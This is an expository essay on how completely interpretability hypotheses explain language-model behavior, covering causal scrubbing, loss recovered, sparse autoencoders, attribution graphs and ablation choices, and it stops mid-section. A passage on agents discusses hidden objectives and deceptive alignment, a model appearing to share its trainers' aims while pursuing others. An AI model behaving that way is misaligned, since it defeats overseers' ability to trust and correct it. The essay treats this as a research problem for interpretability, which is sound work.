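# Measuring how completely an interpretability hypothesis accounts for a model's behavior

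## What it means to account for a model's behavior

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers design the training procedure, but the procedure sets the network's parameters, often billions of them, and nobody writes down the method by which the network copies a name or refuses a request. Researchers try to recover that method from the network's internals. An interpretability hypothesis is a claim about which parts of a network produce a behavior and what each part computes.

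Such hypotheses are nearly always partial. How much of the behavior a hypothesis accounts for is called its explanatory coverage. For a long time, there was no agreed way to measure it. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, opens by criticizing researchers for mostly judging interpretations with ad hoc methods that relied on their own intuitions about the network. Part of the difficulty is that coverage can't be measured until someone specifies what the parts are, what the behavior is, and what would count as getting it wrong.

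### The network as a graph

A computational graph represents a neural network's calculation, with a node for each step and an arrow from each step to any later step that uses its result. A component is any part of this graph that a researcher can intervene on. A component's activation is its value for a given input, usually a vector (a list of numbers). Activations depend on the input, unlike the network's parameters, which are fixed once training ends.

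Most of the research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Every later layer adds something to that vector. The running total at each token position is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

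$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the original token vector. The term $\text{Attn}_k$ is the summed output of the attention heads in layer $k$. An attention head moves information between positions: it computes how much weight to give each earlier token and adds a transformed mixture of their vectors to the current one. $\text{MLP}_k$ is the output of a multi-layer perceptron, a block that transforms the vector at each position separately.

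A final matrix turns the stream into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that really came next, so a worse prediction has a higher loss. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of about 4.6.

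Because the residual stream is a sum, a head in an early layer can feed a head many layers later without passing through anything in between. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) therefore draws arrows between non-adjacent layers too, and the number of possible pathways grows quickly. Researchers also choose how finely to divide the graph. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) treats whole attention heads and whole MLPs as components, but notes that one could instead split an MLP into neurons or merge the heads of a layer. This choice affects what a coverage figure means, because a hypothesis that names an entire MLP as one component can score well while leaving everything inside that MLP unexplained.

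### Behavior as an average

In this literature "behavior" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. Redwood Research defines it with two ingredients, a set of inputs $D$ and a function $f$ that returns a number for each input. The behavior is the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[f(x)].$$

The function runs the network on $x$ and then scores the result, for instance by computing the loss.

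Many language models learn a simple pattern called induction, in which they predict B after text of the form AB…A. For example, if an article has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and the latest word is "Ada", the model predicts "Lovelace". If $D$ consisted only of prompts with this form and $f$ were the loss on B, a hypothesis about how the model finds the earlier A and copies the token after it might be enough. Redwood Research set a harder problem when it studied induction in a small model. It used web text in which induction was likely but not certain to help, and it computed the loss on the actual next token, which need not be B. The model may well use the same heads in both cases, but the hypothesis now also has to cover what determines when the model copies and when it does something else.

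Changing $f$ has a similar effect. Suppose we keep the AB…A prompts but replace the loss with the logit of B minus the logit of some wrong token C. Anything that raises both logits equally now cancels. If B and C are both surnames, a component that only makes surnames more likely no longer needs explaining, although it did when $f$ was the loss, because it lowers the loss. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, recommends logit differences for roughly this reason, since they isolate the behavior of interest. He also says more generally that an explanation is relative to a behavior and a distribution of examples, so an account of why a model copies names does not carry over to why it refuses unsafe requests.

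The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* defends using an average on the grounds that some of a model's output may be noise, and a test that compared the full distribution of outputs would force researchers to explain the noise as well. That seems reasonable, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If a hypothesis makes the loss too high by 0.5 on half of the inputs and too low by 0.5 on the other half, the average loss still matches the model's exactly.

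### Observing and intervening

The easiest way to connect an activation to a behavior is to look for a correlation. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property of the text, such as its length or the grammatical role of a word. A successful probe shows that the property can be recovered from the activation, but not that the model uses it.

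The residual stream can contain information that does not affect the model's output. As Elhage and colleagues explain, information added to the stream persists unless a later layer removes it, whether or not any later layer uses it. For example, in a stream with just two coordinates, an early layer might write the length of the sentence to one and whether the subject is plural to the other. The final layer then chooses between "is" and "are" using only the plural coordinate. A probe recovers sentence length perfectly, and length may even predict the verb if long sentences in the data tend to have plural subjects. Yet overwriting the length coordinate with any number would leave the output unchanged.

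That overwriting is an intervention. The researcher runs the model, replaces the activation of some components with a chosen value, and lets the rest of the computation proceed as usual. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the average effect on a behavior $B$ as

$$s(S,B) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}\left[M(f(x)) - M\!\left(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]})\right)\right].$$

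Here $f$ is the model alone, $S$ is the set of components, $M$ is the performance measure and $\tilde h$ is the replacement value. In the two-coordinate example the effect is zero for length and large for plurality. (What to use as the replacement value is a contested matter, and the answer can change the result a good deal.)

Interventions can also restore information. In activation patching, researchers run the model on a clean prompt, say AB…A, and on a corrupted one with the earlier AB altered so that there is nothing to copy. They then insert a single activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. If this restores the model's preference for B, that activation carried information that the corrupted run had lost.

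Activation patching gives much better evidence than a correlation, though Zhao warns against reading too much into one patch. Even if the patch succeeds, other activations may also contribute to the output. The patched activation may still matter if the patch fails, because the model may have redundant routes to the same output, or the clean value may not fit the altered context.

### Four questions in one

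Suppose a researcher names a dozen attention heads as the source of some behavior and reports that the explanation is 90% complete. "90% complete" could mean at least four things, and a high score in one sense implies little about the scores in the others.

Accounting for a model's behavior could mean that the attention heads named in the hypothesis reproduce the model's output. To test this, researchers leave those heads intact and ablate everything else, replacing the other activations so that they no longer carry information about the input. This is a fair test of whether the heads are sufficient, but reproducing the output is not enough to explain it. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix points out that any function can be rewritten as a lookup table, which matches the original on every input but gives no insight into it.

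A hypothesis can also reproduce the output and still leave out parts that contribute to it. Redwood Research describes a model that relies on a rule of thumb that applies only some of the time, with other components that suppress the rule when it would mislead. On inputs where the rule does apply, the suppressing components only do harm, so a hypothesis that ignores them scores better than it should. In a made-up example where contributions simply add, the rule contributes 10 points and the suppressing components subtract 3, so the whole model scores 7. A researcher who finds only 7 of the rule's 10 points and misses the suppressing components gets a perfect match. Redwood Research's real example comes from the circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads in that circuit, the negative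 name movers, make the right answer less likely.

A hypothesis can also name the right components but be wrong about what they compute. If two features of the input always occur together in the test data, swapping activations between test inputs cannot show which one a component detects. Redwood Research studied a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. In Redwood's account, some heads check both that the string opens with "(" and that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal. If every test string that opened with ")" had also contained unequal numbers, no swap between test strings could have shown whether the heads checked the opening symbol at all. More data of the same kind would not help, because the test requires inputs in which one feature occurs without the other.

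Finally, the hypothesis may fail on untested inputs. Zhao notes that a circuit that explains average behavior can miss a pathway that becomes active only on adversarial or unusual prompts, and that for safety this may be worse than including some redundant parts. If $f$ lies between 0 and 1 and a pathway matters on one input in a million, ignoring it shifts the average of $f$ by at most a millionth. A random test set of 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of containing at least one such input.

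Researchers use "completeness" for different questions among these. Zhao's "completeness test" replaces everything outside the explanation and checks whether the measure is preserved, so it tests whether the explanation reproduces the output. Barez and colleagues also use "completeness" for how much of the behavior the identified components account for, but they classify the experiment of running those components alone as a test of "causal validity". Researchers who study circuits often use the term to mean that nothing has been left out, which is different and harder to establish. When a paper calls an explanation complete, it is safer to check which experiment the paper reports.

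### Policies, rewards and objectives

The behaviors so far have been small, such as copying a token or choosing a verb. The same questions arise for agents, which are systems that act repeatedly and whose actions affect what they observe next. An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action, given what the agent has observed so far. A language model has a policy because choosing a token is an action, and the model's logits determine the probability of each next token. A reward is a number that the training process assigns to what the agent did, and training adjusts the parameters to make highly rewarded actions more likely. An objective, or goal, is an outcome that the agent's actions together serve to bring about.

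A trained agent's objective need not match the reward used to train it. For example, if an agent is rewarded for reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit is in the top right corner of every training maze, the agent might learn to head for exits or to head for top right corners. Either agent would take the same actions and collect the same reward in every training maze, so only a maze with its exit somewhere else would distinguish them.

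The most ambitious claim of this kind about an agent is that its identified objectives account for all of its goal-directed behavior. (Which behavior counts as goal-directed must also be measured, roughly by how much better one predicts the policy by assuming a goal than by assuming none.) All four questions apply to this claim, and each is harder to answer because the claim rules out any further objective, including one that makes no difference on the inputs anyone has tried. The claim is also hard to test in practice because goals tend to show over long runs of actions. Barez and colleagues observe that most current methods for finding circuits trace the computation behind a specific token, and that behaviors which unfold over many tokens remain hard to isolate.

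A gap in this claim is also more serious than a gap in an account of grammar. A hypothesis about verb forms that overlooks how the model handles "neither…nor" will mispredict some verbs in those sentences. The errors are confined to that construction, and if the test text resembles the text the model later processes, they will be about as common in use as in testing. An overlooked objective can influence any decision that affects the outcome it favors, and the resulting actions add up because they all promote that outcome. It can also stay hidden as long as the known and unknown objectives favor the same actions, as with the exit and the corner. Barez and colleagues cite deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its trainers' aims while pursuing others, as a failure that behavior-based safety measures do not reliably address.

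A coverage score does not show whether the behavior a hypothesis leaves out is important. If a hypothesis accounts for 99% of the measured performance, the missing 1% might consist of many minor grammatical patterns, or it might include an objective that rarely affects the model's behavior on the test data. Zhao lists detecting hidden objectives among the hoped-for uses of interpretability, but adds that no general theorem yet shows that the features researchers recover are the unique and complete set of variables inside a model.

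## Share of loss recovered

A loss is hard to interpret by itself. If a model has a loss of 3.0 and a hypothesis preserves a loss of 3.5, the gap of 0.5 could be trivial, or it could be most of what the model learned about the task. Researchers usually deal with this by placing the loss on a scale between the intact model and a floor, the performance that counts as 0% explained. If $L_{\text{hyp}}$ is the loss when the model runs only on what the hypothesis says it needs, then

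$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{floor}} - L_{\text{hyp}}}{L_{\text{floor}} - L_{\text{orig}}} \times 100\%.$$

With a floor of 6.0, the numbers above give (6.0 − 3.5) / (6.0 − 3.0), or 83%.

The result can exceed 100% or fall below 0%. A hypothesis that omits components which hurt the model's predictions on the test inputs, such as the negative name movers, can produce a lower loss than the intact model. In this example, a loss of 2.8 gives 107%, and a loss of 6.6 gives −20%. A negative result can occur when the altered model is confidently wrong, since assigning the right token a probability of one in a thousand gives a loss of 6.9 on that token.

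Redwood Research uses this score for causal scrubbing, its test that swaps activations between inputs wherever the hypothesis permits. It calls the percentage "not very meaningful as a fraction" and treats it as an arithmetic aid for comparing losses. What matters is closeness to 100%, so a hypothesis at 107% does slightly worse than one at 95%. Redwood's floor isn't a state of pure ignorance either. It shuffles the correct answers among the inputs and scores the model's guesses against them, which gives a higher loss than a calibrated guess with no information would. (A different floor would give a different percentage.)

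Another reason not to read the score as a fraction is that the scores for parts of a hypothesis need not add up to the score for the whole. Suppose either of two attention heads can do the same copying job alone. A hypothesis that names only the first head recovers 100% of the loss, and so does one that names only the second. If the model instead needs both heads, each hypothesis alone might recover 0% and the two together 100%. In both cases, we can't say what share of the behavior belongs to each head.

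### Errors that cancel

The formula compares average losses, so opposite errors can cancel. Suppose a test set has two prompts, "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Peru is". The intact model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lima" a probability of 0.1. Under the hypothesis, the probabilities are 0.1 for "Paris" and 0.9 for "Lima". Either way, one loss is 0.11 and the other is 2.30, for an average of 1.20. The hypothesis therefore recovers 100% of the loss, even though it does not match the model's behavior on either prompt.

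Even on a single input, the loss can stay the same when the model's predictions change, because it depends only on the probability given to the correct token. Suppose the correct token after "The cat sat on the" is "mat", and the intact model gives "mat" 0.2, "sofa" 0.7 and "roof" 0.1. If testing the hypothesis leaves "mat" at 0.2 but swaps the other two probabilities, the loss stays at 1.61 even though the model's top prediction changes from "sofa" to "roof".

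An obvious remedy is to ignore the correct answer and compare the two sets of outputs directly. For probabilities, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

where $P$ is the intact model's distribution over next tokens and $Q$ is the distribution under the hypothesis. It is zero only if the two are identical. In the cat example it is 1.17. In the capitals example it is 1.76 on each prompt, if all the remaining probability goes to one wrong token. Since the divergence is never negative, a discrepancy on one input can't offset a discrepancy on another. The comparison also works on text for which nobody knows the right answer.

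Redwood worries about requiring a hypothesis to explain noise. Its example is an untrained network with random parameters. The hypothesis that the network's outputs are unrelated to the correct answers should be enough to explain its poor loss, but a hypothesis that matched its full outputs would have to reproduce every arbitrary detail of the random parameters.

Redwood relies on errors averaging out in one of its toy cases. Networks can represent more features than they have neurons by letting several features share a neuron, but this causes some interference between the features. In Redwood's smallest case, one neuron carries two independent variables, and the output includes an interference term that mixes the two. The hypothesis explains the useful terms and treats the interference as unexplained error. Causal scrubbing then replaces the interference on each input with interference from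 other, randomly chosen inputs. The errors now fall on the wrong examples, but their average effect is about the same, so the loss stays roughly the same. Comparing outputs input by input would count every displaced error against the hypothesis.

Whether this is a flaw depends on the question. Someone explaining why a model does well on average can ignore displaced errors, but someone predicting what it will do on a particular input can't. Redwood also requires the interference to be unstructured. If the model compensated elsewhere for its own interference, the hypothesis would have to describe that compensation too.

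Comparing outputs would also miss some errors. In the earlier example, a researcher who misses both the suppressing components and the part of the rule they cancel still gets a KL divergence of zero. It still seems worth reporting KL divergence alongside loss recovered, because loss alone would not reveal when a hypothesis preserves the model's score but not its predictions. Such a hypothesis has high loss recovered and a large KL divergence.

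### Splicing in a feature dictionary

Researchers use the same score for a different kind of hypothesis. A single activation can carry many pieces of information at once, so naming the component that holds it doesn't explain much. A feature dictionary is a learned set of directions into which researchers decompose activations, in the hope that each direction stands for something recognizable, such as French text or a closing bracket. The usual tool for learning one is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write its basic form as

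$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D.$$

The first equation is the encoder. It turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $h$, whose entries researchers call latents, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The second equation is the decoder. Each latent has its own direction, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the latents to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts both to minimize

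$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|h\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the total size of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ makes the dictionary sparser but the reconstruction worse. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the penalty and kept only the $k$ largest latents for each activation, a design known as TopK.

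A trained dictionary is in effect a hypothesis that its latents contain everything the rest of the model needs from the layer it was trained on. To test this, researchers replace the layer's activations $x$ with the dictionary's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and run the later layers on the result. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes the score using three runs over the same text, one with the original activations, one with the reconstructions and one with the activations set to zero. The zeroed run sets the bottom of the scale, so a dictionary that always outputs zeros scores 0% and a perfect reconstruction scores 100%, as *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes.

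A second measure doesn't need the later layers at all. The fraction of variance unexplained is

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A dictionary that always outputs the mean has an FVU of 1, and a perfect one has an FVU of 0.

A dictionary can do very well on one measure and very badly on the other. The stream in the earlier example had two coordinates, sentence length and plurality, and only plurality affected the choice of verb. Suppose both coordinates average zero, with a variance of 99 for length and 1 for plurality. A dictionary that reconstructs length perfectly and always outputs zero for plurality leaves 1% of the variance unexplained but recovers 0% of the loss on the verb. A dictionary that does the reverse leaves 99% of the variance unexplained but recovers 100% of the loss.

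Real dictionaries are less extreme. When Gao and colleagues held the number of active latents fixed and varied only the dictionary size, squared error and the loss after splicing followed a clean power law. The relationship no longer held when they changed the number of active latents after training. As that number rose above the one used in training, squared error soon became much worse, while the loss worsened less. TopK dictionaries also improved on earlier designs more in loss than in squared error.

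A dictionary could score perfectly on both measures and still explain nothing. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per activation could reconstruct everything by giving each possible activation its own latent. Such a dictionary would be another form of the lookup table from the causal scrubbing appendix.

### Lost performance as lost compute

The largest dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained in 2024 had 16 million latents and covered one layer of GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the network. When they replaced the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, it recovered 98.2% of the loss. They put this number in a footnote because they thought it misleading. The baseline for the score sets the residual stream to zero, which damages the model so much that even a poor explanation scores high.

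In a hypothetical example, the intact model has a loss of 2.0 and zeroing the stream raises it to 12.0. A score of 98.2% then corresponds to a loss of 2.18. A predictor that used only token frequencies might have a loss of 7, which would already score 50%. Most of the scale therefore reflects abilities that any weak language model has, and the difference between a strong model and a mediocre one takes up only the last few percent.

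Gao and colleagues preferred to measure how much compute it would take to train a language model as good as the spliced one. A language model's loss falls slowly and fairly predictably as training compute increases, so one can use that curve to find the compute that corresponds to the spliced model's loss, then divide it by the compute used to train the original. With the dictionary spliced in, GPT-4 had the loss expected of a model trained with 10% of its compute.

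I see no conflict between the two numbers, since both describe the same loss. The second is more informative because small gains near the top of the scale can take a lot of compute. But it is still a function of the average loss, so errors can cancel in it, and it doesn't show which abilities the spliced model lost. A model trained on a tenth of the compute may be bad at different things than the spliced model. Gao and colleagues also used only 64-token stretches of text, which they thought might be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behavior to appear.

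### Better reconstruction and better features

If researchers want a dictionary to find out what a model represents, reconstruction matters less than whether the latents correspond to anything. *SAEBench* tested how closely the two are related. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, and compared them on eight measures, including loss recovered. Other measures tested whether single latents track known concepts, or whether changing a few latents alters one fact and leaves related facts alone (for instance, making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French).

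Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features in a nested hierarchy, ranked fifth of the seven designs on reconstruction when fewer than 100 latents were active, but first on five of the eight measures over much of the usual range of sparsity. Increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally raised loss recovered for every design, but it also worsened a defect called feature absorption, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs.

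Feature absorption can improve the loss while making the features worse. A latent may appear to represent "starts with S" and be active on 95% of the words that do, yet stay inactive on an arbitrary 5% because narrower latents for those particular words also encode the first letter. The reconstruction is just as accurate and uses one fewer active latent on those words, but anyone using the "starts with S" latent to detect words that start with S would miss that 5%.

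Some of this evidence has since weakened. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited several of the measures, including some on which Matryoshka SAEs had done best. Two of the measures, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, ablate the latents associated with a concept and check the effect on classifiers that detect it. With 500 latents ablated, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained dictionary were better than a trained one. Chanin, who also co-wrote *SAEBench*, recommends dropping both. The audit didn't cover absorption, and some of the remaining measures were much more consistent, but none distinguished dictionaries as clearly as plain squared error did. The measures' rankings of a set of very similar dictionaries were nearly unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.08.

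The most stable measure is therefore the one least connected to what researchers want. Synthetic data offers a way around this, because the experimenter chooses the true features and can check whether a dictionary found them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built such a test and found that one design, the Matching Pursuit SAE, reconstructed better by exploiting interference between features, without learning the features themselves. Real models may not be built from features so neatly, but the result shows that reconstruction can improve for the wrong reason even when true features exist.

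### What the dictionaries leave out

The part of an activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct could be noise, features that a larger dictionary would learn, or something that SAEs cannot represent. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tried to distinguish these possibilities by studying the error vector $x - \hat{x}$ directly in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

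The errors were surprisingly predictable. A linear function of the activation accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in the squared length of the error. The whole error vector, including its direction, was harder to predict, with a linear map from the activation explaining 15% to 72% of it depending on the dictionary. The researchers called the part this map predicts "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error". Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

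In the middle layers studied, with the number of active latents held fixed, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant across a wide range of sizes. This suggests that the linear part contains features the smaller dictionaries had not learned. If the trend continues, a larger dictionary of the same kind would never eliminate the nonlinear part. A better procedure for choosing the active latents reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3% to 5% and barely reduced the nonlinear error.

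One might hope that the nonlinear error is junk that the model ignores. Engels and colleagues tested this by adding each part of the error back to the reconstruction and measuring how much of the lost performance returned. Both parts restored performance roughly in proportion to their size, so the model does seem to use the nonlinear error. This makes it harder to write off the remainder as noise, as Redwood does with interference in its toy case. (Redwood's worry was a model that compensates for its own errors, though, and predictable errors aren't proof of that.)

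Engels and colleagues also describe Wes Gurnee's finding, from the same year, that SAE reconstructions raised the loss more than moving the activations the same distance in a random direction. This suggested that SAE errors fall on directions that strongly affect the model's output. Follow-up experiments by Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Daniel Lee changed that interpretation. The gap disappeared when they moved the activation along the difference between two real activations instead of in a random direction.

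A plausible reason is that an activation has thousands of dimensions and real activations vary much more along some than others, so an arbitrary direction mostly lies along dimensions the model uses little. If so, SAE errors do about as much damage as mixing in some of the information from an unrelated text, and they aren't unusually harmful. Either way, the size of an error is a poor guide to its effect unless one also knows its direction.

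### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

A dictionary for one layer doesn't show how the model computed its features or how it uses them afterward. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method for following a computation through a whole language model. The method replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a feature dictionary trained to predict the MLPs' outputs from their inputs. It then draws an attribution graph for a single prompt. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the output logits, and each edge is weighted by the direct effect of one node on another.

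The transcoder never matches the MLPs exactly, so the method adds the difference back as error nodes to make the graph end in the model's real output. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source implementation, computes the effects of error nodes on later features and logits, as it does for features and tokens. But an error node has no interpretation and no inputs in the graph, so researchers can't trace where it came from.

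Because the error nodes restore the output, loss recovered would be 100% for any such graph, however bad its features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore score the graph by how much of its influence passes through error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the input tokens and runs through features, rather than starting at an error node. The completeness score is the average share of each node's incoming influence that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output.

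In a small example graph, an output logit gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node. The feature gets 80% of its input from a token and 20% from an earlier error node. The completeness score is 80%, the explained share at both nodes. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, because it counts only paths that avoid error nodes at both steps. Over ten such steps, the completeness score would stay at 80% and the replacement score would fall to 11%. "Completeness" here refers only to the share of input explained within one graph, and does not mean that a circuit contains everything the model uses for a task.

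Neither score covers attention patterns. The method freezes each head's attention weights and the model's normalization scaling factors at their values on the prompt, which makes the direct effects between features linear and easy to add up. The graph can show what information a head moved, but not why the head attended where it did. In the induction example, a graph for the second "Ada" could show information about "Lovelace" moving from the earlier mention to the output. It would not show how the model found that mention, because the frozen weights already direct attention there. Finding the earlier mention is most of what anyone would want explained about induction, yet a graph could omit it and still have a replacement score of 100%.

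Researchers compute both scores from the graph itself, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the original model works the way the graph depicts. The transcoder is trained only to match the MLPs' outputs, and it may compute them differently. To check this, researchers have to intervene on a feature in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

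## What replaces a removed component

Researchers ablate a component by replacing its output rather than deleting it, because later layers still need a vector from it. The usual replacement values leave different information in place.

Suppose a model is doing the indirect object identification task, in which it has to pick the correct one of two names, and one of its components outputs two numbers. The first is 5 on every such prompt and signals that a name comes next. The second is +1 if the answer is the first name in the prompt and −1 if it is the second, and each case makes up half of the prompts.

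Zero ablation replaces this output with (0, 0), which destroys both signals. Mean ablation uses the average over a set of reference prompts, here (5, 0), so the later layers still receive the signal that a name comes next, but not the signal for which name. Resampling ablation copies the output from another prompt, which gives (5, +1) or (5, −1). This also keeps the first signal, but the second points to the wrong name half of the time. Noise ablation adds random numbers, usually to the token vectors at the start of the model, so the component might output (3.8, 0.4), which keeps a distorted version of both signals.

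Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call an ablation total if the replacement value does not depend on the current input. Zero, mean and resampling ablation are total, while adding noise is partial. In their test of factual recall in the language model GPT-2 XL, the intact model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Adding noise to the subject of the sentence reduced this to 12.3%, and replacing the subject with a single trained constant reduced it to 8.7%. The larger drop is consistent with noise leaving some of the information in place.

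Many researchers copy activations from a matched prompt instead of a random one. For example, the matched prompt for "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" has a first year ending in "01", so that any later two-digit ending is equally valid. This ablation is partial too, because the matched prompt shares most of its words with the original.

### Objections to zero and mean ablation

Redwood Research prefers resampling and raises three objections to zero and mean ablation. One is that both can give the later layers a vector unlike any they normally receive. In the example, the second number is always +1 or −1, so (5, 0) never occurs on a real prompt, and training did not directly constrain how the model responds to it.

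A second objection is that the model's response to the mean value can arbitrarily make performance look better or worse. Redwood imagines a model that predicts a quantity and happens to give larger answers when one of its modules, which is irrelevant on the data in question, is set to its mean. Suppose the mean value raises every prediction by 2 and the true answer is 10. If the model normally predicts 12, ablating the module raises the error from 2 to 4, so the module looks useful. If the model normally predicts 8, ablating it removes the error, so the module looks harmful.

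The remaining objection is that a fixed value removes variation the model may depend on. Redwood's example has three modules, M1, M2 and M3, in a model trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The model normally uses M1 and M2, but if dropout switches M2 off, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. If M2's mean output is zero, zero and mean ablation both have the same effect as dropout, so M3 takes over and M2 appears to do nothing, even though the model relies on it for every ordinary input. Resampling replaces M2's output with its output on another input, which does not resemble dropout, and performance falls.

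Redwood concedes that this example is somewhat unrealistic. Resampling also doesn't avoid the first objection entirely. Each copied vector is realistic, but the combination might not be, for instance if one head's output fits a prompt about Mary while another's still carries information about Alice.

### The least damaging constant

Li and Janson say a replacement value can do damage by deleting information about the input or by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. In the first example, (5, 0) removes the information about which name to choose, while (5, −1) on a prompt that needs +1 also pushes the model toward the wrong name. They argue that a component's importance should reflect only the deletion, so it should be measured by how well the model could have done without the component.

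Their answer is optimal ablation, which sets the component to the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x,a),\, M(x)\big)\right].$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output with component $A$ set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. No total ablation can do less damage on average than setting $A$ to $a^*$. A random replacement that is independent of the input is a constant drawn from some distribution, and the average damage over such constants can't be lower than the damage from the best one. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

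They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using the indirect object task. For the median attention head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. If their argument is right, most of the damage measured by the older methods came from spoofing. With 1,000 connections left intact, the best circuits they found under optimal ablation deviated 62% less from the full model than the best under mean ablation, and 88% less than the best under resampling.

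In Redwood's three-module example, the best constant for M2 would be close to zero, because zero activates M3, so M2 would also look nearly useless under optimal ablation. That is correct as a measure of how well the model could do without M2, but wrong as a measure of whether the model uses M2, which is the question in Redwood's example. Redwood counts the harm from M2's misleading output as evidence that later layers use that output, while Li and Janson would count the same harm as an artifact.

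A good score under optimal ablation supports the claim that a whole circuit can do the task when everything else is held at some fixed setting. However, the constants can supply part of the answer. If the first name were correct for 70% of the prompts, the best constants would favor the first name, and the model would be right more than half the time without using the prompt. The ablation would still be total, because the constants carry no information about the particular input, but the circuit would no longer have to account for the bias toward the first name.

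### Two effects on one score

The replacement value affects a coverage score partly by determining what the circuit has to compute. Mean ablation and resampling preserve any information that is constant across the reference inputs. In the first example, leaving the component's first number out of the hypothesis does not lower the score under mean ablation, because that number stays at 5. Zero ablation sets it to 0, and the model may then not even predict a name.

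Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show that the connections a circuit needs can depend on the ablation method. Their example is a transformer whose workings are known because a compiler built its weights from a short program. At each position, the program reports the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling leaves this information unchanged and the circuit can omit the connection. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit must include the connection.

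Earlier researchers had tested search algorithms that relied on resampling but used the circuit for zero ablation as the correct answer, and the algorithms failed to recover it fully. Miller and colleagues changed the correct answer to the circuit for resampling and adapted two of the three algorithms to ablate connections instead of whole components. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly. They conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit, because the ablation partly determines the task.

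The replacement value can also affect the floor, which is the loss that counts as 0% recovered, when researchers measure that loss by ablating everything. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the loss under the hypothesis is 3.2. With a floor of 8.0, the hypothesis recovers (8.0 − 3.2) / (8.0 − 3.0), or 96% of the loss. With a floor of 5.0, it recovers (5.0 − 3.2) / (5.0 − 3.0), or 90%. The unexplained share rises from 4% to 10% even though the model and its predictions are the same.

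In practice both effects occur together and can change the score in opposite directions. If switching from zero to mean ablation lowers the loss under the hypothesis from 3.2 to 3.1 and the floor from 8.0 to 5.0, the score falls from 96% to 95% even though the predictions have improved.

The floor of the scale, meaning the accuracy of a fully ablated model, can depend on what replaces the removed components. Miller and colleagues tested this on a task where Pythia-2.8B must predict whether a named athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the whole model, its accuracy was about 33%, as expected from guessing. When they resampled every activation from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%, because the copied activations pointed to the wrong sport. If the intact model were always right, a circuit with 33% accuracy would score 0% on the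 mean-ablation scale and 33% on the resampling scale.

### Published circuits under other ablations

The replacement value is one of six choices that Miller and colleagues identify in any test of a circuit.

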